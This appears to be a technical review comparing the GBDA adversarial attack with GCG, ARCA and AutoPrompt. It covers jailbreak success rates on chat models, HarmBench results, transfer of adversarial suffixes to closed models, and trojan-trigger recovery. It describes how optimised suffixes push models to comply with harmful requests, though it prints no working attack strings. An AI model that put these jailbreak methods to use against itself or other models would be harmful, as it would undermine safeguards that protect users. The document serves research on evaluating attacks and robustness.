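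$$\min_{\Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi \sim \tilde P_\Theta} \Bigl[ -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P\bigl(y_i \mid a,\, e(\tilde\pi),\, b,\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}\bigr) \Bigr]$$

Only the attacker's positions have rows in $\Theta$. For each soft sample, the attack places the target after $b$ and runs the model once to get the probability of each target token given the tokens before it.

Suppose the target has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole string has a probability of 0.36, so the loss is −log 0.36, or 1.02. This loss approaches zero only as the probability of that exact string approaches 1, whereas the margin loss reaches zero once any wrong label leads by $\kappa$.

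A model that always outputs its most likely next token will produce the target if each target token is the most likely one at its position, even when the target's total probability is below 1. Jones and colleagues point out that a total probability of at least 0.5 guarantees a match, and they often saw matches at much lower probabilities.

The choice of target also matters. Zou and colleagues' target is a response opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. If the target were only the word "Sure", the attack could produce it with a suffix instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

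GBDA has a harder starting point against a chat model than against a classifier. When it attacks a classifier, the original token at each position starts with a high score, and changing a few tokens is often enough. In a chat attack, the attacker's tokens have no original, so the search starts at random and has to find a useful token for every position. If all the scores start out roughly equal and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, even the highest-weighted token in a soft sample usually has only about a tenth of the weight. The model then receives something close to an average of thousands of tokens, so the first gradients carry little information about any real text.

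The similarity penalty serves no purpose here because there is no original text to compare the new tokens with. A fluency penalty would still make sense, but an attacker who doesn't mind gibberish has no reason to use one, and Jones and colleagues left it out when they measured success rates. Dropping both penalties allows any text, which should make the search easier. Trials on chat models without them therefore test GBDA's search but not its attempt to keep texts fluent and close in meaning to an original.

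Finally, the chat markers separate the attacker's tokens from the reply. If a prompt ends with "Merry", a language model is likely to continue with "Christmas", so an attacker who controls the last words before the output can set up a phrase for the model to complete. A marker prevents this because the model starts a new message instead of finishing the phrase. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks are much easier without such markers.

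### Producing a chosen phrase with GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones and colleagues ran GBDA in an easier setting, on a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Neither is a chat model, so there were no chat-formatting markers or refusals, and the attacker controlled every token before the output.

The task was to find a prompt of two to eight tokens that the model would continue with a particular toxic comment. The prompt couldn't share any token with the comment, so the attack couldn't succeed by getting the model to copy from the prompt. Jones and colleagues took the comments from a dataset of replies to online articles, keeping those that at least half of the annotators had rated toxic. This gave 68 comments of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. They ran each method five times per comment, and the success rate is the average over all runs.

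On GPT-2, GBDA succeeded less than 1% of the time with three-token comments. Among the three-token comments that at least one method could get GPT-2 to produce, GBDA succeeded on 4%, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt and 58% for ARCA. On GPT-J, GBDA struggled to find any working prompts.

A second task was to make the model produce the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. GBDA never exceeded a 5% success rate on either model. On GPT-2, with no restriction on the prompt's tokens, AutoPrompt averaged 58% and ARCA 72%.

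These results rule out two obvious explanations for GBDA's failures on chat models, because GPT-2 and GPT-J have no safety training and no markers stood between the prompt and the output in this experiment. GBDA had also worked well on GPT-2 when Guo and colleagues used the model as a classifier. The main difference is the goal, since flipping a label is far easier than producing chosen words. Zou and colleagues similarly suggest that strong attacks on language models took so long to appear because earlier work concentrated on simpler problems such as fooling classifiers, where the hardest part was keeping the new text close to the original.

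Jones and colleagues may have put GBDA at a disadvantage by taking only the most probable token at each position in the finished table, which gives a single text. Guo and colleagues drew up to 100 texts from the table and needed only one to work. A table that produces only an occasional success would therefore probably count as a failure in Jones and colleagues' experiment. ARCA and AutoPrompt, by contrast, test real tokens throughout the search and can stop as soon as a prompt works.

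### Thirty tokens inside a conversation

Carlini and colleagues adapted the attack to a chat format. They took harmless conversations from Open Assistant, a dataset of exchanges between people and an assistant, and cut each one off after a random number of turns. The attacker could then change up to 30 tokens in the user's message, either before or after the user's question. The attack aimed to make the model produce a toxic word or phrase of one to three tokens, and succeeded if it appeared anywhere in the reply.

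| Model | GBDA, tokens before the question | GBDA, tokens after the question | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12% | 16% | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA | 1% | 10% | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 1% | 6% | 8% |

The margins of error are between 1 and 6 percentage points, so GBDA's results on Vicuna are indistinguishable from zero.

GBDA did better on GPT-2 here than it had with the three-token comments, despite the added markers. It had 30 tokens to adjust instead of at most eight, some target phrases were shorter, and the phrase could appear anywhere in the reply. Even with these advantages, it succeeded about a fifth as often as ARCA.

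On LLaMA, which had no training to refuse, the attacks worked much better when the adversarial tokens were closer to the reply. Moving them from before the question to after it raised ARCA's success rate from 2% to 61% and GBDA's from 1% to 10%. When the question comes after the adversarial tokens, the model seems to respond mainly to the question, which is ordinary text that the attacker can't change.

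Vicuna is a version of LLaMA trained further on conversations. With the attack tokens placed after the question, ARCA's success rate was 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, and GBDA's was 10% and 1%. GBDA's result on Vicuna was near zero partly because the search was already weak on models that refuse nothing, and partly because the chat model was harder to attack, which reduced both methods' success rates by a factor of eight to ten.

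It isn't entirely clear which chat model the paper tested. It describes Vicuna as a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid harmful output, but its list of models links to StableVicuna, a variant also trained with human feedback. This extra training might make StableVicuna harder to attack than the ordinary Vicuna in other studies.

Carlini and colleagues suspected that the attacks were too weak for these failures to be evidence that Vicuna was safe. They checked this with test cases where they knew a working input existed.

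### Exact strings and harmful requests

A month after that paper appeared, Zou and colleagues used GBDA as a baseline for GCG. They attacked two chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and gave each method 20 tokens and 500 steps. For GBDA, they optimised 16 random starts in parallel and kept the best result.

Zou and colleagues set two kinds of goal, with 100 examples of each. In the first, the attacker's tokens formed the whole user message, and the model had to output an exact harmful string. In the second, the tokens followed a harmful request as a suffix, and the attack succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. The researchers also fitted a single suffix to 25 requests at once and tried it on 100 new ones.

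| Model | Method | Exact strings produced | Loss on the strings | Requests, one suffix each | New requests, shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 5.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 0.9 | 45% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 0.3 | 56% | 84% |

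Exact strings are a hard test. The strings ranged from 3 to 44 tokens and averaged 16, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{72}$ different strings of that average length.

The losses suggest that GBDA wasn't close to succeeding. If they are averages per token, as is usual for this kind of loss, a loss of 2.9 means that Vicuna typically gave each target token a probability of about 5.5%. For Llama 2, the figure is 0.7%. With GCG, Vicuna's figure was about 90%. Drawing more texts from GBDA's table probably wouldn't close a gap that large.

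The results on harmful requests are more informative, because many different replies count as a success. On Vicuna, GBDA succeeded only 4% of the time. AutoPrompt did nearly as well as GCG on the same model, so the task wasn't especially hard for a search that tests real tokens.

GBDA's search may have contributed little even to that 4%. When GBDA optimised a suffix for each request, it did no better than when it reused one suffix on requests the suffix had not been fitted to, which succeeded 6% of the time. Each test had only 100 requests, so the difference could easily be chance. But if optimisation were responsible for the successes, the individually fitted suffixes would probably have done better. Vicuna may have answered a few of the requests even without an optimised suffix.

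### The direct-request baseline

A model may answer some requests without any attack, so an attack's success rate needs to be compared with the success rate of the same requests sent on their own. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) included this baseline, which it calls a direct request, in its comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models.

HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests. Its 200 "standard" behaviours are requests with no accompanying text or image. The model answers each one with up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. A classifier then decides whether the reply carries out the request or clearly tries to. A reply with faulty code still counts, because the aim is to measure the model's willingness rather than its skill.

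GBDA needs a model's weights, so Mazeika and colleagues could run it only on open models. They report results for 19 of them, and the table shows nine of those.

| Model | Direct request | GBDA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 7.0% | 8.5% | 79.5% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 14.0% | 33.6% | 80.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 16.3% | 90.0% |
| Koala 13B | 29.5% | 71.7% | 83.0% |
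| Orca 2 13B | 44.0% | 32.2% | 58.0% |
| Koala 7B | 49.5% | 73.4% | 82.5% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 74.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 80.0% | 90.5% |
| Average of all 19 models | 29.6% | 34.0% | 69.1% |

GBDA's highest success rate was 80%, on Zephyr, whose developers hadn't trained it to avoid harmful output, but asking Zephyr directly worked 83% of the time. On Llama 2 7B Chat, which refused every direct request, GBDA never succeeded, although GCG found working suffixes for at least a third of the requests.

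On the 19 models tested with both methods, GBDA succeeded 34.0% of the time and direct requests 29.6%, a difference of 4.4 points. GBDA did better than direct requests on eight of these models, worse on nine and exactly as well on two. The published averages, 34.0% for GBDA and 23.9% for direct requests, differ by about ten points because the average for direct requests covers 29 models, including closed ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 that refused most or nearly all requests.

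On average, 70.4% of the requests failed when made directly. GBDA's net gain equals about 6% of those requests, and GCG's about 56%.

Most of GBDA's gain comes from the two Koala models, early chat models based on LLaMA. Without them, its average advantage over a direct request falls to about one point. On Koala the improvement is too large to be chance, but it may not come from GBDA's search. Two other weak methods did about as well on Koala 7B. PEZ, which also searches in a continuous space, reached 61.2%, and an adapted version of Wallace and colleagues' trigger search, which updates each token only once, reached 72.5%. Since such different searches had similar results, the most likely explanation is that almost any string of odd tokens weakens Koala's refusals. A suffix of random tokens would have tested this, but Mazeika and colleagues' list of methods doesn't include one.

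Adding a suffix can also make an attack less successful than the direct request alone. GBDA's success rate was 11 points lower than the direct request's on SOLAR and 12 points lower on Orca 2 13B. Gibberish after a request may confuse the model, so that it doesn't understand the request or replies to something else. Zou and colleagues saw GPT-4 ask for clarification when they gave it an overly long suffix.

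The same pattern is stronger for HarmBench's 100 "contextual" behaviours, which pair a request with a passage of text. On the same 19 models, direct requests succeeded 52.8% of the time on average, compared with 47.1% for GBDA.

The most extreme case is a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to refuse requests with suffixes from GCG. It answered 48% of direct contextual requests but only 0.8% of those with a GBDA suffix, apparently because the training had taught it to treat strange suffixes as a sign of an attack.

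### Why the results for Vicuna differ

GBDA succeeded on 4% of requests to Vicuna-7B in Zou and colleagues' experiment and on 16.3% in HarmBench. These rates are not directly comparable because the two experiments had little in common beyond the name of the model.

HarmBench used Vicuna 1.5, which is based on Llama 2. Zou and colleagues probably used an earlier version, based on the original LLaMA. The requests also differed. Zou and colleagues took 100 from their own benchmark, AdvBench, which has 500 requests but only 58 distinct behaviours by Mazeika and colleagues' count.

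The experiments also judged replies differently. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the AdvBench evaluation looks for particular phrases, mainly to detect refusals. On HarmBench's standard behaviours, this method agreed with human judges 71% of the time, compared with 95% for the HarmBench classifier. The method's measured success rates also shifted by up to 30% when only the permitted reply length changed. Earlier papers had used different lengths, so Mazeika and colleagues conclude that comparisons between those papers are effectively meaningless.

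Most of the apparent conflict disappears when the results are compared with how often Vicuna complies without an attack. In HarmBench, Vicuna complied with 21.5% of direct requests but only 16.3% under GBDA. If the earlier Vicuna complied with even a few of the AdvBench requests when asked directly, the 4% rate would be no more impressive. Neither figure is evidence that GBDA made Vicuna more compliant.

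### Whether GBDA had a fair trial

All of these results come from researchers who used GBDA as a baseline. Most were presenting their own method, so they had less reason to tune GBDA carefully than its inventors would have had.

Jones and colleagues give the clearest account of their tuning. They started from Guo and colleagues' code, tried six learning rates between 0.005 and 1, and found that 0.1 worked best. They ran 200 iterations, twice as many as in the original paper, with eight random starts in parallel to make the amount of computation comparable with ARCA's. GBDA took 20.4 seconds per attempt, while ARCA needed an average of 11.5 seconds to find a working prompt for a three-token comment, so GBDA didn't fail for lack of time. A different temperature or starting score might have helped, but the improvement would have had to be very large to change the result.

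The comparison with GCG was less even. GCG used a forward pass for each of its 256,000 candidate swaps. With 16 starts and 500 steps, GBDA would need 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward passes if it drew one soft sample per start at each step. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total equals about 24,000 forward passes, less than a tenth of GCG's budget. Zou and colleagues list GBDA's settings when describing the baselines but don't explain there how they chose them.

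However, computing power is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave every method the same computing budget on newer models, and GBDA was still among the weaker methods.

Mazeika and colleagues say they adapted GBDA "using insights from GCG", following Zou and colleagues' version. The two sets of results are therefore not fully independent, and a flaw in the adaptation could affect both. HarmBench measures success as the share of an attack's texts that work, which is stricter than Guo and colleagues' rule that one success in 100 draws was enough.

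ARCA far outperformed GBDA with targets of one to three tokens, but that doesn't show it would have done well with the longer targets used in attacks on chat models. Mazeika and colleagues left ARCA out of HarmBench because its code didn't give good results beyond a few target tokens.

### Results from 2026

Vicuna, Koala and Llama 2 are now old, and GBDA can't be run on closed models. Researchers still include it in comparisons on open models.

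*Claudini* (2026) measured how well different methods could force five open models to produce a chosen output. The newest of these models was Qwen-2.5-7B, from 2024. GBDA's average loss was about 11, compared with 9.24 for AutoPrompt and 4.43 for GCG. A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 the same probability would have a loss of 11.8 per token, so if the published losses are also per-token averages, GBDA made little progress towards its targets.

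In the same study, tuning GCG with Optuna, a program that automatically searches for good settings, lowered its average loss by about a quarter, from 4.43 to 3.26. The same proportional reduction would bring GBDA's loss to about 8, still far above GCG's loss without tuning.

*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) reports GBDA success rates of 0%, 4.17%, 8.33% and 54.17% on four models. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 24 requests, of which GBDA would have succeeded on 0, 1, 2 and 13. The rates varied similarly in HarmBench, where they depended mostly on how readily each model complied without an attack. The 54.17% rate should therefore not be credited to GBDA's search unless it clearly exceeds that model's rate of compliance with direct requests.

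The low rates may also be partly due to quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. The study found that GCG performed much worse than expected on quantised models, and suggests that quantisation makes the gradients less accurate. This would probably affect GBDA more, because it depends on gradients more heavily than GCG does.

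## Tests in which a successful input is known to exist

GBDA's near-zero success rate against Vicuna could mean that almost no text would have made Vicuna misbehave, or that such texts exist and GBDA can't find them. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers can run the attack on problems known to have a solution. If the attack fails on those too, its failure against a model is weak evidence that the model is robust.

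### Planting a solution in an image classifier

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a test of this kind for image classifiers. They take a classifier designed to resist attacks and replace only its last layer. They train the new layer to separate altered copies of one image that lie well inside the range of changes the attacker may make from copies that lie exactly at its edge. The original image is grouped with the inner copies, so every copy at the edge gets a different label from the original while staying within the attacker's limit. Each copy at the edge is therefore an adversarial example, and a good attack should find one nearly every time.

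Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, all of which stronger attacks can break. In 11 cases, the developers' attack failed the test. One of these attacks found an adversarial example in only 4% of test cases, and Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to an error in the evaluation code. After they fixed the error and gave the attack more steps, it passed every test case. It also cut the defended model's accuracy to 1% or less, although the developers had reported 60%.

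Passing the test doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound, since two flawed evaluations passed. A test can also be so hard that even a good attack fails it. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore run random guessing alongside the attack to show how difficult each test is. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues say weak evaluations remain common and blame unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets, among other things.

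Brute force can also provide a known solution. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) used it on images in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. An image has too many dimensions to search completely, so they searched slices of one to six dimensions on a grid, then ran a gradient attack within the same slices. They tested a defence that makes gradients less useful. Of the images that at least one of their searches had shown to be vulnerable, the grid search found 95% and a single run of the gradient attack found 63%. Without the defence, the figures were 98% and 92%. The defence made adversarial examples harder to find by gradient descent but did not remove them.

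### One-in-a-million outputs from GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues adapted the brute-force approach to text. They built each test case as follows:

1. They took a short piece of text from Wikipedia and kept it fixed.
2. They put many different token sequences in front of it, and recorded what GPT-2 produced after each one. Even two tokens allow about 2.5 billion sequences with GPT-2's vocabulary, so they sampled a million when there were too many to try.
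3. They kept the case only if GPT-2 nearly always produced the same output but occasionally produced a different one.
4. They chose the rarest output as the target. The attack then had to find tokens to put in front of the fixed text that would make GPT-2 produce it.

One example uses the word "Barack", which a language model will nearly always continue with "Obama". But if the text before it is "The first name [", the model is likely to continue with a closing bracket. An attack passes this test if it finds any preceding text that makes the model produce the bracket. "Barack" stays fixed between the attacker's tokens and the output, much like the marker at the start of a reply in a chat.

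Carlini and colleagues chose the target last because even brute force might not find a prompt for a target chosen in advance. As a result, the targets were harmless. Each had a probability of about one in a million, and the attacker could change 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. In further runs, the attacks could use up to ten times as many tokens as the original test allowed. The table shows the average pass rates over eight sets of tests.

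| Tokens the attack could use | GBDA | ARCA | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 3.1% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Twice as many | 6.2% | 14.6% | 100% |
| Five times as many | 8.8% | 25.8% | 100% |
| Ten times as many | 9.5% | 30.6% | 100% |

Brute force passes every test by design, because each test uses a case where brute force had already found a successful input. Fresh random guesses are a more informative comparison. If one sequence in a million works, about 31,500 guesses would match GBDA's 3.1% success rate, and about 118,000 would match ARCA's 11.1%. With Guo and colleagues' original settings, GBDA processes 1,000 soft samples and draws at most 100 real texts, so the gradients probably helped. But an attacker who ignored the gradients and guessed for longer would have done better.

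At these pass rates, a failed attack is only weak evidence that no working input exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists. If GBDA would find an existing input 3.1% of the time, its failure should lower that estimate only to 49.2%, and a failure by ARCA should lower it to 47.1%. Failure by an attack that finds 90% of existing inputs would lower it to 9%.

The tests may be harder than the attacks they stand in for, the risk that Zimmermann and colleagues describe. In the chat-format trials on GPT-2, GBDA succeeded in up to 16% of cases and ARCA in up to 84%, far more often than in these tests. The 3.1% figure may therefore understate GBDA's chance of finding a harmful text when one exists. But GBDA still failed more than 90% of the tests when given ten times as many tokens, which should have made them easier.

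Carlini and colleagues used only GPT-2 because brute force takes a lot of computation. They argue that aligned models are harder to attack, so attacks that fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to work on them. That is reasonable, but a high pass rate on GPT-2 would not have shown that the attacks work on aligned models, because the tests measure only control over a model's output, and an attack on a chat model also has to overcome its training to refuse.

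### Image inputs and a conjecture that GCG confirmed

The failures on GPT-2 showed that the attacks were too weak to establish that Vicuna was safe, but not that Vicuna was vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues' evidence for its vulnerability came from models that accept images, on which their attack succeeded in every case.

These models turn an image into a series of vectors in the same space as the token embeddings, and the language model processes them as if they were tokens. Every step from pixel to output has a gradient. Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels for up to 500 steps, until the model began its reply with the harmful text they had chosen. Small changes to the noise were enough, although the attack did not limit their size.

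One of the models, Mini GPT-4, uses Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so some sequences of input vectors do make Vicuna produce toxic text, and ordinary gradient descent can find them. But those vectors don't have to match the embeddings of any real tokens. Zou and colleagues similarly found it "relatively trivial" to attack chat models by adjusting embeddings freely, but the resulting embeddings usually didn't correspond to any text. The image attacks make it more plausible that harmful text inputs exist, but don't prove it.

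Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might be able to make an aligned language model produce harmful output. They based this on the success of the image attacks and on the text attacks' failure to find solutions known to exist. They also proposed that researchers treat any future attack as reliable only after it passes their tests.

About a month later, Zou and colleagues published GCG, which made Vicuna comply with 99% of harmful requests. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both papers. The results aren't exactly comparable, because the two papers measured success differently and may have used different versions of Vicuna. Still, GCG confirmed the conjecture as Carlini and colleagues had worded it, and made weak search by far the more likely explanation for GBDA's failure.

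A failure by GCG can be just as ambiguous. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests when it searched for a separate suffix for each, but a single suffix it fitted to 25 requests worked on 84% of new ones. Although the two figures come from different sets of requests, the gap suggests that many of the failed searches missed a suffix that would have worked.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, tested attacks on two models in which the organisers had planted trojans, so successful inputs were known to exist. A model with a trojan has been trained to produce a particular output when it receives a secret trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition and compares several methods on the smaller model, a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters.

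The organisers had trained 1,000 triggers into the model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Competitors received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They had the model's weights, and their method could run for up to two days on one A100 GPU.

The competition used two scores, each from 0 to 1 and based on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Recall compares each planted trigger with the closest one submitted. The other score, which the organisers call the reverse-engineered attack success rate, compares the target with the model's output given a submitted trigger.

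| Method | Recall of planted triggers | Match between output and target |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| Universal triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

GBDA's recall was below chance, and the winning team's was no better than chance. According to Maloyan and colleagues, randomly chosen sentences that resemble the known triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 because some of their words match by accident.

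A strong search can still have low recall, because many inputs other than the planted triggers also produced the targets. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the track for the smaller model, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that they found inputs for every target but couldn't identify the planted triggers. When they started GCG at a planted trigger, it moved to a different text with a lower loss about two thirds of the time. A method that only minimises the loss would therefore tend to miss the planted triggers.

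The output score is a better test of the search. GBDA scored only 0.056, which means its inputs produced text that barely resembled the targets. Working inputs can't have been rare, since most competing methods scored close to 100% and even simple gradient-free evolutionary searches found them.

But GCG scored only 0.068 with its public code, so this comparison gives little reason to rank it above GBDA. Straznickas and colleagues report that the organisers had trained the model to resist GCG and PEZ. Their team overcame this with a modified loss, better starting points and careful tuning, and they report that their changes to GCG's settings cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17. Similar work on GBDA might have raised its score too, but GBDA would have needed a large improvement to match even ARCA's 0.358.

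Planted triggers may also differ from the weaknesses that models acquire by accident. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, a post about a 2023 contest for image models, gives this warning, though it recommends trojans as a basic check because their designers know the right answer. This is less of a problem for the output score, since most of the winning inputs had not been planted. But the model had learned to produce those exact target strings, which probably made the task easier than on an ordinary model.

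### Recovering the exact input

A newer test avoids the problem of unplanned solutions by giving the search more information about the output. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) gave a model a random input of one to ten tokens and recorded all its logits for the next token. Different inputs almost always produce different logits, so only the original input should match them exactly. The search succeeds only if it recovers every token in the right order.

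Skapars and colleagues' own method, SODA, recovered 79.5% of the inputs to a language model with 33 million parameters. PEZ recovered 14.1%, GCG 11.8% and ARCA 10.1%. They didn't test GBDA, but SODA is closely related to it because both fit a table of token scores by gradient descent. Unlike GBDA, SODA adds no Gumbel noise and checks real tokens at every step. Its success shows that searching through blends of tokens can beat token substitution, at least on a small model when detailed information about the output is available.

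An attacker who wants a chat model to produce a target string has much less information, because the string specifies only which words should appear. When Skapars and colleagues gave the methods 25 tokens of output text and no logits, SODA recovered 3.6% of the inputs and GCG 1.7%. These rates can't be compared with attack success rates, because an input that produced the right text still counted as a failure if it wasn't the original.

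Tests like this can also show when a failed search is informative. With access to the logits, SODA finds about 90% of four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, so a failure after that many steps is good evidence that no four-token input produces the output. For ten-token inputs, it finds only 13.6% even with up to 100,000 steps, so a failure could easily mean that SODA missed an input that exists.

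## Texts optimised on one model and tried on another

GBDA's table of token probabilities suits transfer attacks because the attacker can sample a practically unlimited number of different texts from it, so a text that fails on the second model uses up only one query. The attacker also needs only a label from the second model, unlike in query-based word-swap attacks, and can keep sampling until that label is wrong.

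### From GPT-2 to other classifiers

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-2 classifiers on the same datasets as the BERT classifiers they wanted to fool. For each of 1,000 inputs per task, they fitted a table of token probabilities on GPT-2, sampled up to 1,000 texts from it, and tried them on BERT one at a time. The limit in their direct attacks was 100 texts. The results table shows BERT's percentage accuracy after each attack, with the average number of queries in brackets.

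| Task | GBDA, fitted on GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 8.8 (107) | 10.6 (213) | 12.6 (357) | 13.0 (419) |
| Yelp | 2.6 (43) | 5.1 (273) | 6.6 (743) | 12.0 (434) |
| IMDB | 8.5 (116) | 11.4 (454) | 13.6 (1,134) | 24.0 (592) |
| MNLI, second sentence edited | 2.3 (37) | 7.9 (19) | 9.6 (78) | 25.4 (68) |
| MNLI, first sentence edited | 10.8 (133) | 11.9 (44) | 25.3 (152) | 36.2 (120) |

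GBDA left BERT with the lowest accuracy on every task and needed the fewest queries on news and reviews. But on MNLI, BERT-Attack needed only a third to a half as many queries as GBDA, so Guo and colleagues' statement that GBDA used a similar or smaller number in all settings isn't quite right.

Failed inputs seem to account for most of GBDA's queries. If each one uses all 1,000 draws, the 8.8% of AG News inputs that BERT still classifies correctly contribute 88 of the average 107 queries per input, which leaves about 20 for each success. All the other query counts in the paper fit the same pattern. So when a table works on the second model, it usually does so within a few dozen draws, and an attacker who stopped after 100 would probably miss few successes.

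The query counts exclude the computation on GPT-2, where the attacker has to train a classifier and then run 1,000 forward and backward passes to fit each table. A low query count still helps an attacker if the target's owner charges for queries or watches for suspicious ones, but it doesn't mean GBDA takes less computation overall than BERT-Attack.

One table can be used against several targets, so it doesn't have to be optimised again for each one. Guo and colleagues reused their GPT-2 tables against three more transformers, all of which had accuracies above 93% before the attack. On AG News articles, accuracy fell to 7.5% for ALBERT and 10.7% for RoBERTa. On IMDB reviews, it fell to 13.1% for ALBERT, 17.4% for RoBERTa and 12.1% for XLNet. They didn't run the other attacks on these models, so these results can't be compared across attacks.

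### Larger edits transfer better

On Yelp, the transfer attack, which used GPT-2's gradients, left BERT with 2.6% accuracy, while the direct attack on BERT's own gradients left it with 4.4%. The transfer attack more likely did better because it had ten times as many draws and changed the texts more than because GPT-2's gradients were a better guide to BERT's mistakes. The average similarity between altered and original reviews was 0.83 in the transfer attack and 0.94 in the direct attack. On AG News, the figures were 0.69 and 0.80.

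Guo and colleagues also tested similarity penalty weights of 50, 20 and 10 on AG News. With a lower weight, GBDA made more aggressive changes and needed fewer queries to reduce the accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT to a given level.

Transfer results are harder to interpret when the edits may have changed a text's meaning. If an edit turns a positive review into a negative one, every competent classifier will change its answer, and the text will transfer without exposing any weakness. Transfer is evidence of a shared flaw only if the original label is still correct, which becomes less likely as the edits get larger. Guo and colleagues didn't ask people to label the transferred texts.

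The experiment also lacks a control using texts drawn from a table before any fitting. Such texts contain random replacements, and some would fool BERT within 1,000 tries. Without knowing how many, we can't tell how much the fitting on GPT-2 contributed.

### Without the target's training data

An attacker may not know which data the target's developers used. To test this case, Guo and colleagues fitted tables on a sentiment classifier trained on one of two review sets, Yelp or IMDB, and used them to attack a classifier trained on the other. The results table shows the target's percentage accuracy after the attack. Before the attack, accuracy was 96% to 98% on Yelp and 88% to 94% on IMDB.

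| Model used for fitting → model attacked | Trained on IMDB → trained on Yelp | Trained on Yelp → trained on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 → GPT-2 | 22.1 | 3.2 |
| XLM → XLM | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| BERT → BERT | 19.3 | 15.4 |
| GPT-2 → BERT | 26.1 | 11.1 |

The bottom row is the hardest test because both the model and the data differ. The change of data mattered little on IMDB, where BERT's accuracy was 11.1%, compared with 8.5% when both classifiers had the same training data. On Yelp, accuracy was 26.1% instead of 2.6%, although the attack still changed nearly three quarters of BERT's correct answers. This is a fairly mild change of data, since both datasets contain English reviews with the same two labels.

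Zou and colleagues mention a theory by Ilyas and colleagues that would explain such results. Classifiers learn some features that predict the label well in the training data but can be destroyed by a small change to the input. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features, even if their architectures differ.

### From open chat models to closed ones

A literature search found no measurement of GBDA texts on a closed chat model. Mazeika and colleagues give no GBDA results for any of the closed models in HarmBench. One practical reason is that GBDA rarely finds texts that work even on the open chat model it runs on, so there is little to transfer. The evidence on transfer to closed models therefore comes mainly from GCG. It shows whether adversarial text can transfer at all, but not whether GBDA texts would.

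Zou and colleagues fitted two suffixes to 25 harmful requests on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model. They then added the suffixes to 388 requests, which they sent to five closed models. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Text sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
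| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four texts succeeds | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The best-known figures are in the bottom row, which uses the most generous way of counting. The PaLM 2 figure is more generous still, because Zou and colleagues checked eight replies to each text and counted a success if any was harmful. The 2.1% on Claude 2 amounts to only about eight requests.

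Mazeika and colleagues got much lower rates for transferred GCG suffixes: 38.9% on GPT-3.5, 22.0% on GPT-4 and 2.7% on Claude 2. Most of the difference comes from the counting method, since HarmBench reports the share of individual texts that succeed. Zou and colleagues' rates for single suffixes were not far from HarmBench's, at 34% to 47% on GPT-3.5, 29% to 35% on GPT-4 and 0% to 2% on Claude 2.

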